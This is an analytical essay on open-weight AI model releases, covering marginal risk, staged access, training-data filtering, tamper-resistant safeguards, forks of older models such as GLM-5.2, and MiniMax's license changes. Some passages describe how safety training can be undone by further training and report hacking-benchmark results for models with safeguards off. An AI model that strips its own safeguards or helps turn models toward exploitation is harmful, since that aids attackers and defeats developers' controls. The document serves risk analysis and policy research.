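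Defenders of open weights also argue that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. Users in the Hacker News thread named several free text-to-speech models that they considered as good as VibeVoice or better, and one described a rival's voice cloning as "wildly impressive". If a fraudster could easily have used one of those instead, neither releasing VibeVoice nor withdrawing it changed the risk much.

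The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar position in 2024. According to Toh and Jain, it found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time. It recommended that the government build up its ability to monitor the risks and act if they grew.

Marginal risk is a sensible standard, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies two weaknesses in it. It is hard to estimate how a model will change the risk of harm before anyone has used it, and small increases can add up. If ten developers each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little, although the tenth model may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. Because none of the developers can recall its weights, an underestimate is hard to correct.

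This last point is the best argument for treating open releases more cautiously than hosted ones. It justifies more testing before release when a model might be very dangerous, but not keeping every model closed, because even a bad mistake with a weak model would do little harm.

### What developers can do before release

Since withdrawal is unreliable, safety researchers want developers to find problems while they can still withhold the weights. One way is staged access, in which the developer offers the model to auditors first, then to progressively larger groups, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming happens.

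Staged access might well have helped with VibeVoice. Microsoft discovered misuse within about ten days of release. If it had spent those days offering the model only through a website, it could have seen some of the same behavior and withheld the weights. People might have behaved better on a service they knew Microsoft could monitor, so a trial without misuse wouldn't have proved that the model was safe to publish. But the trial would have delayed the release only briefly.

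Toh and Jain propose something more permanent. They would divide AI systems into three tiers:

- Models for learning would have deliberately limited abilities, and anyone could download them.
- Models for research and business would be more powerful. Users might have to register and prove their identity, and the weights might or might not be open.
- Frontier models would be available only to approved organizations through controlled services that keep records of use.

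Independent bodies would assign each system a tier based on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The strictest of these four results would set the tier, so a developer couldn't get a powerful model into the open tier by calling it educational.

VibeVoice doesn't fit this scheme neatly because it is small and has no autonomy but has one obvious harmful use, impersonation. A regulator could leave it open because of its size or restrict it because of that danger. Toh and Jain also admit that their system would concentrate powerful AI in fewer hands, that weights could still leak, and that developers in some countries would publish regardless. They expect it to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive, but not to end it.

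Filtering the training data can make the weights themselves safer. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place, so a little further training can bring that knowledge back. If the developer removes dangerous material before training begins, the model never learns it, and an attacker has to teach it from scratch. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model and greatly reduced its knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. The filtering also removed many harmless documents.

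The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts filtering at ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defenses that developers add after training. But the results vary a lot. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works better on whole fields of science than on general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. It may also be a poor fit for hacking, because defending computers requires much the same knowledge as attacking them.

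Voice cloning is harder still to filter out, since a model that can speak in many voices has already learned most of what cloning requires. Microsoft instead limited the smaller speech model it released in December 2025 to a fixed set of voices and, according to AEmotion Studio, held back the component needed to add new ones. Microsoft gave the risk of deepfakes as one reason and invited people who wanted a custom voice to contact its team. By July 2026, the restricted model had 649,000 downloads on Microsoft's page, far more than the 1.5B model that can clone voices. The restricted model is also smaller and faster, so this doesn't prove that people are indifferent to cloning, but a developer can evidently leave out a dangerous feature and still attract a large audience.

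Researchers are also trying to build safeguards that survive later training. Casper and colleagues accept that someone with enough data and computing power can undo any such safeguard, so the realistic aim is to increase how much of both they need. A developer can check whether it has succeeded by attacking its own model before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by training versions of it for harmful tasks, and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. This is a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses dangerous questions, but it covers only the methods OpenAI tried, and someone with a copy can keep trying new ones for years.

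All these methods are at an early stage. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called technical protections for open-weight models "immature", and the main report three months later listed their real-world effectiveness as a key gap in the evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends tools for tracing harmful models back to their source, because prevention will sometimes fail after the weights are public.

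## Whether a fork of model weights can compete like a fork of software

When Redis tightened its license, Amazon, Google and others turned the last permissive version into a lasting competitor. A company that objects to the license on a new AI model can also go back to an older version, which is easier to keep running than an old database. But the company probably has less to gain from developing that version further, because models become outdated within months and it can usually switch to a better rival model with a permissive license. Developers who restrict their models risk losing customers, but probably more to other models than to forks of their own.

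Z.ai's two latest large models are a good test of whether a fork can compete. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT License on June 16, 2026, and announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. GLM-5.2 is still under the MIT License, but GLM-5.3's license requires the largest hosting companies to pass a security review. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the two share a base model and "every gain comes from post-training". In post-training, a developer takes a model that has already learned from a huge body of text and trains it to do particular kinds of work well. So anyone with a copy of GLM-5.2 has roughly what Z.ai started from, and may legally try to make the same improvements.

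### Keeping an old model running

A database that nobody maintains becomes unsafe as attackers find its flaws, and it may stop working when the software around it changes, so Valkey needed engineers from the start. Model weights don't deteriorate in this way. The programs that run them need upkeep, but each program runs many different models, so the users of one old model don't have to do that work themselves.

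SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* lists at least five programs that can run GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 has the same architecture, so a program that supports it should also run GLM-5.2. A company that rejects the new license and keeps using GLM-5.2 can therefore benefit when others maintain these programs for GLM-5.3.

Running a large model is still expensive. In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, and 24% named maintenance and updates. But people who use the newest open models face the same challenges, so these give them little reason to leave an old one.

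### Why outside work on a model doesn't accumulate

Software forks improve through many small additions. An engineer at Ericsson can fix one bug in Valkey, everyone gets the fix, and later work builds on it.

Popular models attract far more outside work than any database fork, but that work is scattered. Constellation Research cites a Hugging Face count of 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. By the fall the total had passed 170,000, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site ifeng. Valkey had only a few dozen regular contributors, but they were all improving the same program, while each Qwen derivative is a separate file. If one team makes Qwen better at law and another at medicine, nobody can combine their improvements as reliably as they could combine two bug fixes. People do merge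 models, but the merged model can lose some of what each team added.

Much of the outside work also isn't meant to make the model more capable. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes a growing group of organizations that compress, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models. GLM-5.3's page listed 37 compressed versions and only three fine-tunes, which is unsurprising because few people have the computers to retrain a model with 753 billion parameters.

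AI agents may reduce the skilled labor needed for post-training. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 attempts by agents to post-train base models. The agents reliably prepared data, ran the training and submitted a model that beat the base on all seven benchmarks (standard tests). In one run, Claude Code raised a model's score on a set of math problems from 0.10 to 0.65 within four hours. Improving a base model is much easier than improving GLM-5.2, because a base model has had no post-training and GLM-5.2 has had a lot. But the results suggest that a small team could now run a project that once needed a large one.

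### What a fork of GLM-5.2 would have to match

The table gives some of the scores from Z.ai's model card. The last column is for the version of V4-Pro that DeepSeek released, also under the MIT License, the day before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 (MIT) | GLM-5.3 (restricted) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (MIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long programming tasks | 46.2 | 66.9 | 62.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work | 81.0 | 88.2 | 87.9 |
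| AutomationBench, office workflows | 26.2 | 48.2 | 43.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions, with tools | 54.7 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| GDPval-AA v2, professional work (a rating, not a percentage) | 1508 | 1769 | 1590 |

Z.ai ran most of these tests itself, but outside results also show a large improvement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored GLM-5.3 at 60 on its overall index, seven points above GLM-5.2. For its fall report, Hugging Face ran models through one common setup, and GLM-5.3 solved 69% of the DeepSWE tasks.

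Z.ai's model card doesn't give the cost of the extra training, so any estimate of what a fork would spend is rough. The fork gets the base training for free. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the model from which Z.ai developed GLM-5.2, describes base training that began with 27 trillion tokens of text and code. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, and GLM-5 uses about 40 billion parameters at a time, so training on those tokens takes about 6.5 × 10^24 operations. If a rented chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour (both assumptions), this would cost about $9 million.

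Suppose the post-training that produced GLM-5.3 took as much computing again. This is a guess, because Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai "substantially scaled post-training" but gives no figure. Failed experiments and salaries would add to the cost, and this kind of training tends to use chips less efficiently because the model has to write out long attempts at each task. But even if the true figure were $50 million, the companies restricted by GLM-5.3's license could afford it, since they all have more than $10 billion in revenue, and many of them already own the computers.

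Rebuilding the training tasks would probably be harder than paying for the computing. Z.ai used a large, varied set of environments, simulated workspaces where the model attempts a task and gets a score. In one, the model had to find out why a training system had slowed down, fix it, and prove that the fix didn't make the output worse. Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them too. Another agent checked that each task was solvable, and the grading counted only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

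Z.ai has published its training software, called slime, but not the data specific to GLM-5.3, so anyone forking the model would need their own tasks and graders. The fork could end up better than GLM-5.3 at some things and worse at others, which might be fine for a company that mostly wants one of the things it does better.

A cloud company could do all this, much as Valkey's backers did for Redis, but it has less reason to. Z.ai isn't asking for payment, so a fork would mean spending millions of dollars and several months to avoid a security review. That makes sense only for a company that fears what the review might reveal or what Z.ai might demand. Hosts have a better financial reason to fork in the case of Kimi K3, since Moonshot reportedly wants a share of their revenue. But its predecessor, K2, is much smaller, and further training alone probably wouldn't close the gap.

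### Groups that have continued older models

Nobody appears to have continued GLM-5.2 as a general-purpose competitor to GLM-5.3. Several groups have continued other open models for a single field, though.

The clearest success is in law. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, worked with the company Applied Compute to post-train GLM-5.1, an earlier model under the MIT License. The test had 180 legal tasks with about 10,000 grading criteria in total. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* reports that post-training raised the share of criteria the model met from 85.3% to 91.3%, higher than for any other available model, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The share of tasks on which it met every criterion rose from 5.9% to 12.6%, second to Opus 4.8. The post-trained model did slightly worse in a few areas of law that were rare in the training data.

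Harvey doesn't say what this cost, but its result shows that outsiders can improve a permissively licensed model until it outperforms the best closed ones in a field they know well, at least on their own benchmark.

Another group post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash for operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling (*SLAI T-Rex-V2*, 2026). Cisco made a small cybersecurity model from one of IBM's Granite models, according to Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*.

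None of these projects seems to have been a response to a license change, and none tries to keep up with its original model in every area. A company like Harvey can also start again from a better model when one appears. It could reuse its graders and its tools for reading documents, but it would have to repeat the training. Valkey's developers never have to start again like this, which is a big reason a software fork can last for years.

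NVIDIA, whose revenue is far above Z.ai's threshold, lists GLM-5.2 in its model catalog as ready for commercial use. This is the more common way to use an old permissive version, with a large company offering it unchanged and leaving the development to others.

### How fast models age, and how easily users switch

When GLM-5.2 came out, it ranked first among open models and third among all models on Artificial Analysis' index, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. On July 27, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which scored seven points higher. So GLM-5.2 led the downloadable models for at most six weeks. Raschka counted six other notable open-weight releases in one week shortly before K3's.

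Valkey began with a version of Redis that had no obvious replacement, and its developers had time to improve it. By contrast, if a fork of GLM-5.2 took six months to catch up with GLM-5.3, several better models would probably be available by then.

An old model can still be good enough for a lot of work. Mozilla compared open and closed models by the length of task they can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would take. It estimated that the open models were about four months behind, but that this mattered mainly for tasks of eight to twelve hours, because both kinds could do shorter tasks and neither could do longer ones. An old model should likewise lose value mainly on tasks near the limit of its ability, and a company that uses it to sort customer emails may never notice the difference. An old model can also be cheaper to use than its successor. In Artificial Analysis' tests,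 GLM-5.2 cost $0.44 per task, compared with $0.68 for GLM-5.3. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks downloads on Hugging Face, found that American models stayed relatively popular long after release.

Users who do need something better can often get it without waiting for a fork. DeepSeek's MIT-licensed model closes at least two-thirds of the gap between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on four of the five benchmarks in the table, but less than a third on professional work. Z.ai also offers the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT License. Hugging Face's *Add evaluation results* lists its scores as 63.4 on DeepSWE and 84.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, both higher than GLM-5.2's. A company that spent millions improving GLM-5.2 at programming would therefore have to beat a model that Z.ai gives away.

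Because many models share an interface, companies can also use several at once. Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey used both open and closed models. 龙玥's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* cites a UBS report from June 2026 on "model routing", in which companies send simple tasks to cheap models and only the hardest to expensive models. A company with such a system can replace one model without rebuilding the rest.

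Switching models takes effort. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, and a company like Harvey would have to retrain. A company in a regulated industry may also need to repeat its safety checks.

### When to stay on the old version

A company that uses an old version should stay on it as long as:

monthly loss from falling behind × months of use < cost of leaving

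The cost of leaving is the cost of accepting the new license or of switching to another model, whichever is lower.

Suppose a cloud company makes $200,000 a month less with the old model than it would with the new one. Accepting the new terms would cost it $4 million in legal work, delays and concessions, while switching to an equally good rival with a permissive license would cost $1.5 million, mostly for testing. The company should stay with the old model if it plans to close the service in six months, because staying would cost only $1.2 million. If it plans to run the service for two years, it should switch to the rival now, because staying would cost $4.8 million.

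The loss usually grows as newer models come out. If it is $200,000 in the first month and rises by $200,000 each month after that, it totals $4.2 million over six months, and even the company with the short plan should switch.

If a fork cost $9 million and removed the loss entirely, the company would still do better to switch for $1.5 million than to pay for the fork alone. The fork would be cheaper than switching only if more than six companies in the same position split the cost equally. Valkey's backers shared costs this way, but unlike this company, they had no permissive rival that was so easy to adopt.

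If DeepSeek, Google and the other developers of good permissive models all restricted their next models, switching would no longer avoid the new terms, and a shared fork could become the cheapest option. Any developer that restricts its license relies partly on its competitors' permissive models to make a fork of its own model less attractive, but its customers will switch to those same competitors.

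### An outdated model can still do harm

Fast aging helps a developer that wants to charge for its next model, because businesses compare the free version with what their competitors are using, and it loses commercial value by itself. Fast aging does much less for a developer worried about misuse, because someone planning a break-in needs only a model that is good enough for the job, and an old copy still works as well as it did before better models came out.

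On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. An unmodified copy of GLM-5.2 will have the same ability in five years as it has today, but better hacking tools could make it more useful to an attacker without any retraining. Harvey found a similar effect in legal work, where most models did better after it improved the tools and instructions around them.

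The harm an old model can do may still fall over time as defenders fix the flaws it can find, though this could be slow. SemiAnalysis relays Z.ai's report that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and that they were 26.6 years old on average. Newer models are now finding such flaws much faster, which should leave fewer targets for old models, but only on computers whose owners install the fixes.

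A fork could also reproduce the danger the developer was trying to control. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended. Someone who continued training GLM-5.2 to get a better programming model might see a similar increase. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The MIT License would not require the maker of a fork to do the same.

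A test of Kimi K3 suggests this risk shouldn't be overstated, though it offers little reassurance about GLM-5.3 or a fork that matched it. In July, the American and British AI safety institutes tested K3 on the 41 ExploitBench tasks, and it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. But K3 scored only 32.2% on the benchmark in Z.ai's tests, well below GLM-5.3.

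### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be monthly usage of GLM-5.2 before and after Z.ai released the GLM-5.3 weights in late August. Download counts don't provide this. Hugging Face's *AI Trends 2026-07* (2026), in a copy saved on August 21, shows 2.77 million downloads for GLM-5.2 but doesn't give the period they cover. The GLM-5.3 weights weren't out yet, so the figure can't show how anyone responded to the new license, and comparing it with GLM-5.3's monthly downloads would be misleading.

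Hosts have better data, because they know how much text each model processes for paying customers. OpenRouter already publishes weekly figures for the requests it handles. Such figures would need to cover the large cloud companies too, since those are the companies GLM-5.3's license restricts.

A fall in GLM-5.2's usage wouldn't by itself show that the restriction in GLM-5.3's license failed to deter people, because users leave old models anyway. The upgrade from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2 offers a comparison, since both models had the MIT License. If large hosts moved to GLM-5.3 as quickly as they had moved to GLM-5.2, the new license probably made little difference to them. If they stayed on GLM-5.2 longer or switched to DeepSeek, the license probably mattered. This test would be much better than anything published so far, but still rough, because the two upgrades also differed in size and price.

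If a cloud company or a group of hosts released a general-purpose fork of GLM-5.2 that matched GLM-5.3, and kept it competitive through another round of releases, that single example would make the history of software forks look like a much better guide to model forks than it does now.

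## What happened when a developer changed the license of a published model

Most AI developers that tightened their terms did so only for new models. MiniMax came closer to changing the terms of a model people already had. It published MiniMax-M2 under the MIT License in October 2025, then relabeled the same weights "modified-mit". In April 2026 it released MiniMax-M2.7 under a license that bans unauthorized commercial use, and users accused it of replacing a more permissive license.

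MiniMax changed M2's license label after publication, so people who had already downloaded the model can probably keep using it under the MIT License. The evidence suggests that MiniMax changed M2.7's label a few hours before release, when the public didn't yet have the weights.

### MiniMax-M2

TechNode's *MiniMax releases M2 open source model offering double speed* (2025) reported on October 28 that the model's weights were on Hugging Face. A user there, CyborgPaloma, started a thread titled *YES!!* to congratulate the company on choosing the MIT License, but later complained, "you switched to a modified MIT after the fact without saying anything?"

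The repository supports this account. In the commit *Update LICENSE*, MiniMax replaced the label "mit" at the top of the model card with "other", named the new license "modified-mit" and linked to a license file on GitHub. Despite its title, the commit changed only the model card, so the weights stayed the same.

The order of events is clearer than the exact date of the change. Hugging Face numbers the discussions and proposed edits on a model's page in a single sequence. CyborgPaloma's thread is number 12 and the license edit is number 39, so MiniMax proposed the edit after users had started praising the MIT License.

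In an edit titled *update README*, MiniMax changed the license on M2's model card to MIT, apparently from Apache 2.0. If the edit came before the public release, as it may have, it affected nobody. If the page was already public, the first people to download M2 could claim the Apache license, which would be better for them than MIT because it is expressly irrevocable.

The new condition probably required users to display the model's name. *MiniMax MIT Variant 2025*, an entry in the public license catalog ScanCode LicenseDB, is a MiniMax license that adds one sentence to the MIT text. That sentence requires anyone who uses the software in a commercial product to "prominently display 'MiniMax M2.7'" on the product's user interface. The copyright notice is from 2025, before M2.7 existed, so MiniMax seems to have reused an older text and updated the name. But CyborgPaloma expected people to reply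 that only millionaires would have to ask permission, which suggests that M2's condition may have been different or may have applied only to large businesses.

CyborgPaloma objected less to the size of the restriction than to M2 no longer counting as open source. The complaint that the developer did not announce the change seems at least as fair, because a company that had chosen M2 for its MIT label would have had no reason to check the model's page again.

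### MiniMax-M2.7

M2.7's license allows noncommercial use on terms like those of the MIT license. Commercial use requires written authorization from MiniMax, and the product must display "Built with MiniMax M2.7". Commercial use includes paid products that rely on the model and fine-tuned versions deployed for a commercial purpose.

According to Old Zhang's AI Learning, in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, MiniMax's M2.7 "switched" its license to forbid commercial use. Users who looked at the commit history say the change came before the public release, rather than after people had been able to download the model under freer terms, as "switched" might suggest. In a thread on MiniMax's page for M2.7, one linked to a commit with the license "they had 6 hours before public release" and called that license much more reasonable. A poster in *MiniMax M2.5 released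 (not available on HuggingFace as of now)*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, also thought the company had made the change just before release.

Another user replied that the earlier file, called LICENSE-MODEL, had never taken effect. MiniMax had probably planned to release M2.7 on much the same terms as the previous model, M2.5, then replaced them with a noncommercial license at the last moment. M2.5's repository also has a file called LICENSE-MODEL, which permits commercial use but bans certain purposes, including military ones. The user who examined M2.7's earlier file complained about the second item on its list of prohibited uses, and the second item on M2.5's list is the military ban.

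The commit history can't fully confirm this, because it records when MiniMax changed a file but not when it made the repository public. The six-hour figure is reliable only if the user knew the release time. If the page was visible earlier, even briefly, someone could have downloaded M2.7 with the old file. NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* (2026) gives April 11 as the release date on Hugging Face, but not the hour.

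### Why MiniMax restricted commercial use

Ryan Lee, who handles developer relations at MiniMax, explained the decision on X on April 13 and then in the Hugging Face thread. Lee said other companies had been offering poor versions of MiniMax's models under its name. Some had compressed the weights too heavily or set the model up incorrectly, and others had quietly substituted a different model. Users who tried these services concluded that MiniMax's models were mediocre, and hosts that ran the models properly got less attention.

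The license addresses this problem by requiring hosts to ask permission, which lets MiniMax refuse careless ones. But it also restricts many companies that don't contribute to the problem. For example, a business that runs M2.7 privately to analyze its own sales can't damage MiniMax's reputation with anyone else's customers. The requirement to display the name could even make the problem worse, because a bad host that complied would be advertising its product as MiniMax's. Several users suggested that the company enforce its trademark instead.

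Money was probably a reason too. Lee described the license as an attempt to balance openness with "business sustainability". The blog Old Zhang's AI Learning argues that Chinese cloud companies had begun selling cheap coding subscriptions based on open models, taking customers from the developers that had paid to train the models. This is the blogger's explanation rather than MiniMax's, but it explains a ban on all commercial use better than the complaint about quality does.

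Lee also said that some people at MiniMax had opposed releasing M2.7's weights, and called the license "the best outcome I could get". Lee warned that a backlash would help those colleagues argue against the next release. Outsiders can't check this account, which was a convenient one to give angry users. But if it is true, the realistic alternative to the noncommercial license may have been a closed model rather than another permissive release. Despite the backlash, MiniMax later published another open model, M3, on looser terms.

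### Objections and revisions

The first question in the thread was whether someone could use M2.7 to write code for a commercial application, and the license was unclear on this. One user argued that even a hobbyist who used it for a weekend fix to Linux would break the terms, because companies use Linux to make money. That reading seems too broad. The license defines commercial use as use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation", and someone fixing a graphics bug to play a game at home doesn't intend either. A freelance programmer who uses M2.7 on a client's project is much more likely to be breaking the terms.

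Users also objected to calling M2.7 open source, and to calling its license "modified MIT" when it removes the commercial rights MIT is known for. In another thread on MiniMax's page, others replied that the company had given away a very expensive model and that people should stop complaining about the terms. Both sides have a point, but only the criticism of the labels is about accuracy. A company can reasonably keep commercial rights to its model, but a label containing "MIT" will lead some businesses to think they have those rights.

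MiniMax responded to both criticisms. Lee agreed that "modified MIT" had been a poor choice and changed the label. According to Old Zhang's AI Learning, Lee also said that using a self-hosted copy for coding was "absolutely allowed and free". MiniMax then added a fifth clause to the license. The amended text, in ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*, explicitly permits "personal use, including self-hosted deployment for coding", as well as noncommercial research and teaching by nonprofits and academics.

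The new clause helps the hobbyist more than the freelancer. It covers developing applications, but only as an example of personal use, and paid work for a client may not be personal. The freelancer could point to Lee's statement, which had no such limit. However, one user had already objected that an employee's promise is no substitute for clear terms, because the employee may lack the authority to interpret the license.

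Someone later asked Lee to apply M3's license to M2.7 as well, in order to use the older model professionally.

### Conflicting descriptions of the licenses

A careful person who relied on news reports could have got the terms of all three models wrong.

| Model | How others described its license | What MiniMax's repositories show |
|---|---|---|
| M2 | MIT | MIT, later "modified-mit" |
| M2.5 | MIT, or modified MIT | A "modified-mit" label and a separate model license |
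| M2.7 | Modified MIT | A noncommercial license |

*Open-Weights Coding Leader*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described MiniMax's M2 model as free for commercial use under the MIT License. This was correct when the model was published but became outdated when MiniMax changed the license label.

The license of M2.5, released in February 2026, is less clear. The Decoder's *MiniMax M2.5 promises intelligence too cheap to meter* reported that the model used the MIT License, but MiniMax's page labels the license "other" and names it "modified-mit". The European Open Source AI Index's *Minimax-M2.5* (2026) also lists it as modified MIT and notes that the Open Source Initiative hasn't approved it.

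Even the label is incomplete. SemiAnalysis points out that it links to one license file while the repository also contains another, the MiniMax Model License. ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Model License M2.5* lists nine prohibited uses, including fully automated decision-making that harms a person's legal rights. MiniMax may terminate the license of anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the model. Disputes go to arbitration in Singapore.

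If the only license is MIT with a duty to display the model's name, an insurer that uses M2.5 to reject claims automatically can continue as long as it shows the name. Under the model license, it may have to stop using M2.5 altogether. The model license defines the "Model" to include both the code and the weights, so the two licenses don't simply cover one each. A cautious company would assume that the stricter terms apply, or ask MiniMax.

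The mistake about M2.7 came partly from MiniMax's own label. NVIDIA lists the model under a "Modified MIT License", the description that Lee withdrew. Someone who read only that listing might expect a requirement to display a name, not a ban on unauthorized commercial use.

### Hosts and copies

At least one host, Ollama, obtained a commercial license for M2.7. Ollama helps people run models on their own computers and sells access to hosted models. It states that its cloud service is "officially licensed with MiniMax for commercial usage". This is a small success for the new terms, because Ollama would not have needed to ask for permission under the MIT License.

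Other hosts' positions are less clear. Fireworks AI's *MiniMax M2.7* (2026) shows that Fireworks created its paid listing on April 12, a day after the release date NVIDIA gives. Fireworks may have arranged permission beforehand. One user in the Hugging Face thread pointed out that Fireworks had a commercial agreement with Moonshot, and thought MiniMax would probably make similar deals or was already making them. NVIDIA probably had MiniMax's approval, since MiniMax's model card directs people to NVIDIA's service.

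At least one copy of M2 has the earlier label. ModelCloud converted the weights to another format and published them as MIT. The copy is undated, but ModelCloud probably copied the model card while M2 was still under the MIT License. The card describes M2 as having 230 billion parameters, a detail MiniMax added in the same edit that changed the label to MIT. It lacks a line about software that MiniMax had added by the time it switched to "modified-mit". The timing isn't certain, because ModelCloud rewrote the top of the card and could have deleted that line.

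If that dating is right, people who download ModelCloud's copy have a good argument that they have MIT rights too.

### What an early downloader could prove

Suppose Ana downloaded M2 on the day of its release and now sells access to it without displaying its name. MiniMax tells her that this violates the modified license. In a US copyright case, a user who relies on a license normally has to show that it exists, so Ana needs evidence that MiniMax offered these weights under the MIT license.

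Her best evidence is MiniMax's own commit introducing "modified-mit", which also shows the "mit" label it removed. Git, the system that records changes on Hugging Face and GitHub, calculates each commit's identifier from its contents and the identifier of the commit before it. If MiniMax altered an old commit, its identifier and all the later ones would change, and anyone with an earlier copy of the history could show the difference.

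Hugging Face's download tool also normally stores a model in a folder named after the commit it came from. If Ana's folder matches a commit from before the license change, she can link her copy to the MIT label. This doesn't prove when she downloaded it, because people can still fetch an old commit while the repository is up. To prove the date, she would need a server log or a dated backup. The date might not matter, since the MIT License grants permission to anyone who obtains a copy, but it would matter if a court decided that MiniMax's offer had ended when the label changed.

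MiniMax's best reply would be that the label was a mistake. The model card linked to a license file on GitHub, which has a separate history. If that file already contained the extra condition on the day of release, MiniMax could argue that it had never offered M2 under the plain MIT License. Ana would answer that she had reasonably believed a label the company wrote. She would have a much stronger case if she had saved the license file and it contained only the MIT text.

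Saving a model card doesn't preserve the license terms if the card only links to them. ModelCloud's copy of the card still has an "MIT" badge, but the badge links to the current version of MiniMax's license file on GitHub. When MiniMax edits that file, everyone who follows the link sees the new terms, including people who downloaded the model under the old ones.

Records kept by someone other than MiniMax or Ana would help establish dates, because a commit's date can come from the uploader's own computer, whose clock may be wrong, and MiniMax could delete the whole repository. CyborgPaloma's thread is useful because Hugging Face recorded when it began, and CyborgPaloma had no reason to invent an MIT license while congratulating MiniMax on it. Press reports are weaker evidence, given that The Decoder also described M2.5 as MIT-licensed.

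Someone who wanted to use M2.7 commercially under the pre-release license file would have a much harder case. They could show that the file existed, but would also have to show that MiniMax had offered the model to the public on those terms. If the users are right about the six hours, MiniMax could say the file was a draft it had replaced before anyone received the weights.

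## Whether a license can reserve the power to restrict use later

The MIT License gave MiniMax no way to change the terms for people who already had M2. A developer that expects to want more control later can instead choose a license that reserves powers such as updating the list of banned uses or ending a user's permission. Google, Meta and others have released models under such terms.

Clauses that reserve the power to restrict use later probably give a developer some leverage over a company that accepted them and has a business to lose. They do little to stop someone who runs a copy in private, and they may not bind a person who got the model from a mirror site.

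### What five licenses reserve

The best-known licenses of this kind are the OpenRAILs, short for "open and responsible AI licenses". They grant broad rights for free, much as Apache 2.0 does, but include a list of banned uses. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) is the version written for image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Its 11 bans include ones on harassment, medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime.

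Falcon 180B is a language model from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in the United Arab Emirates. TII (2023) based the model's license partly on Apache 2.0 but required users to follow a separate policy on its website. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which apply to the Gemma models released before Gemma 4, and Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* also rely on separate use policies. MiniMax (2026) put the prohibited uses for its M2.5 model in the license file itself.

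The table shows which powers each developer reserved.

| License | Change the banned uses | Restrict use remotely | Require the latest version | End the license after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | No | Yes | Yes, with "reasonable efforts" | No express clause |
| Falcon 180B | Yes | No | No | No express clause |
| Gemma, before version 4 | Yes | Yes | At first, but Google dropped this | Yes, and the user must delete the model |
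| Llama 4 | Unclear | No | No | Yes, and the user must delete the model |
| MiniMax M2.5 | No | No | No | Yes, and the user must delete the model |

### Changing a use policy after release

A license can incorporate a second document by reference, which means users must follow that document as if it were part of the license. The developer can then edit the second document without changing the license. The clearest example is Falcon 180B, whose developer, TII, defines its use policy as "the latest version from time to time" and tells users to monitor the web page where it appears. If TII banned a new use in 2027, it could argue that the ban applied to someone who had downloaded the model in 2023.

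Users noticed this when the model came out. In *What are the key differences between "Falcon-180B TII license" and Apache 2.0*, wrh00 asked whether TII could change the policy at any time and "effectively nullify" the license. The worry is reasonable, but TII also called its grant of rights irrevocable, and a court would have to reconcile the two clauses. It would probably accept a new ban on some kind of fraud more readily than a ban on all commercial use, which would take back much of what TII had irrevocably granted.

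TII doesn't seem to have used this power. A copy of its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) saved in July 2026 still had the original date. The policy bans only illegal uses, harm to minors, harmful falsehoods and harassment.

Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also reserves the right to make updates. Meta's position is less clear. The Llama 4 license requires users to follow a policy posted online, and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) tells them where to find the "most recent copy", but neither passage states that a new copy binds people who accepted an old one. Mitchell (2024), in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, noted that Meta wrote a new policy for Llama 3.1, which suggests that each model keeps its own.

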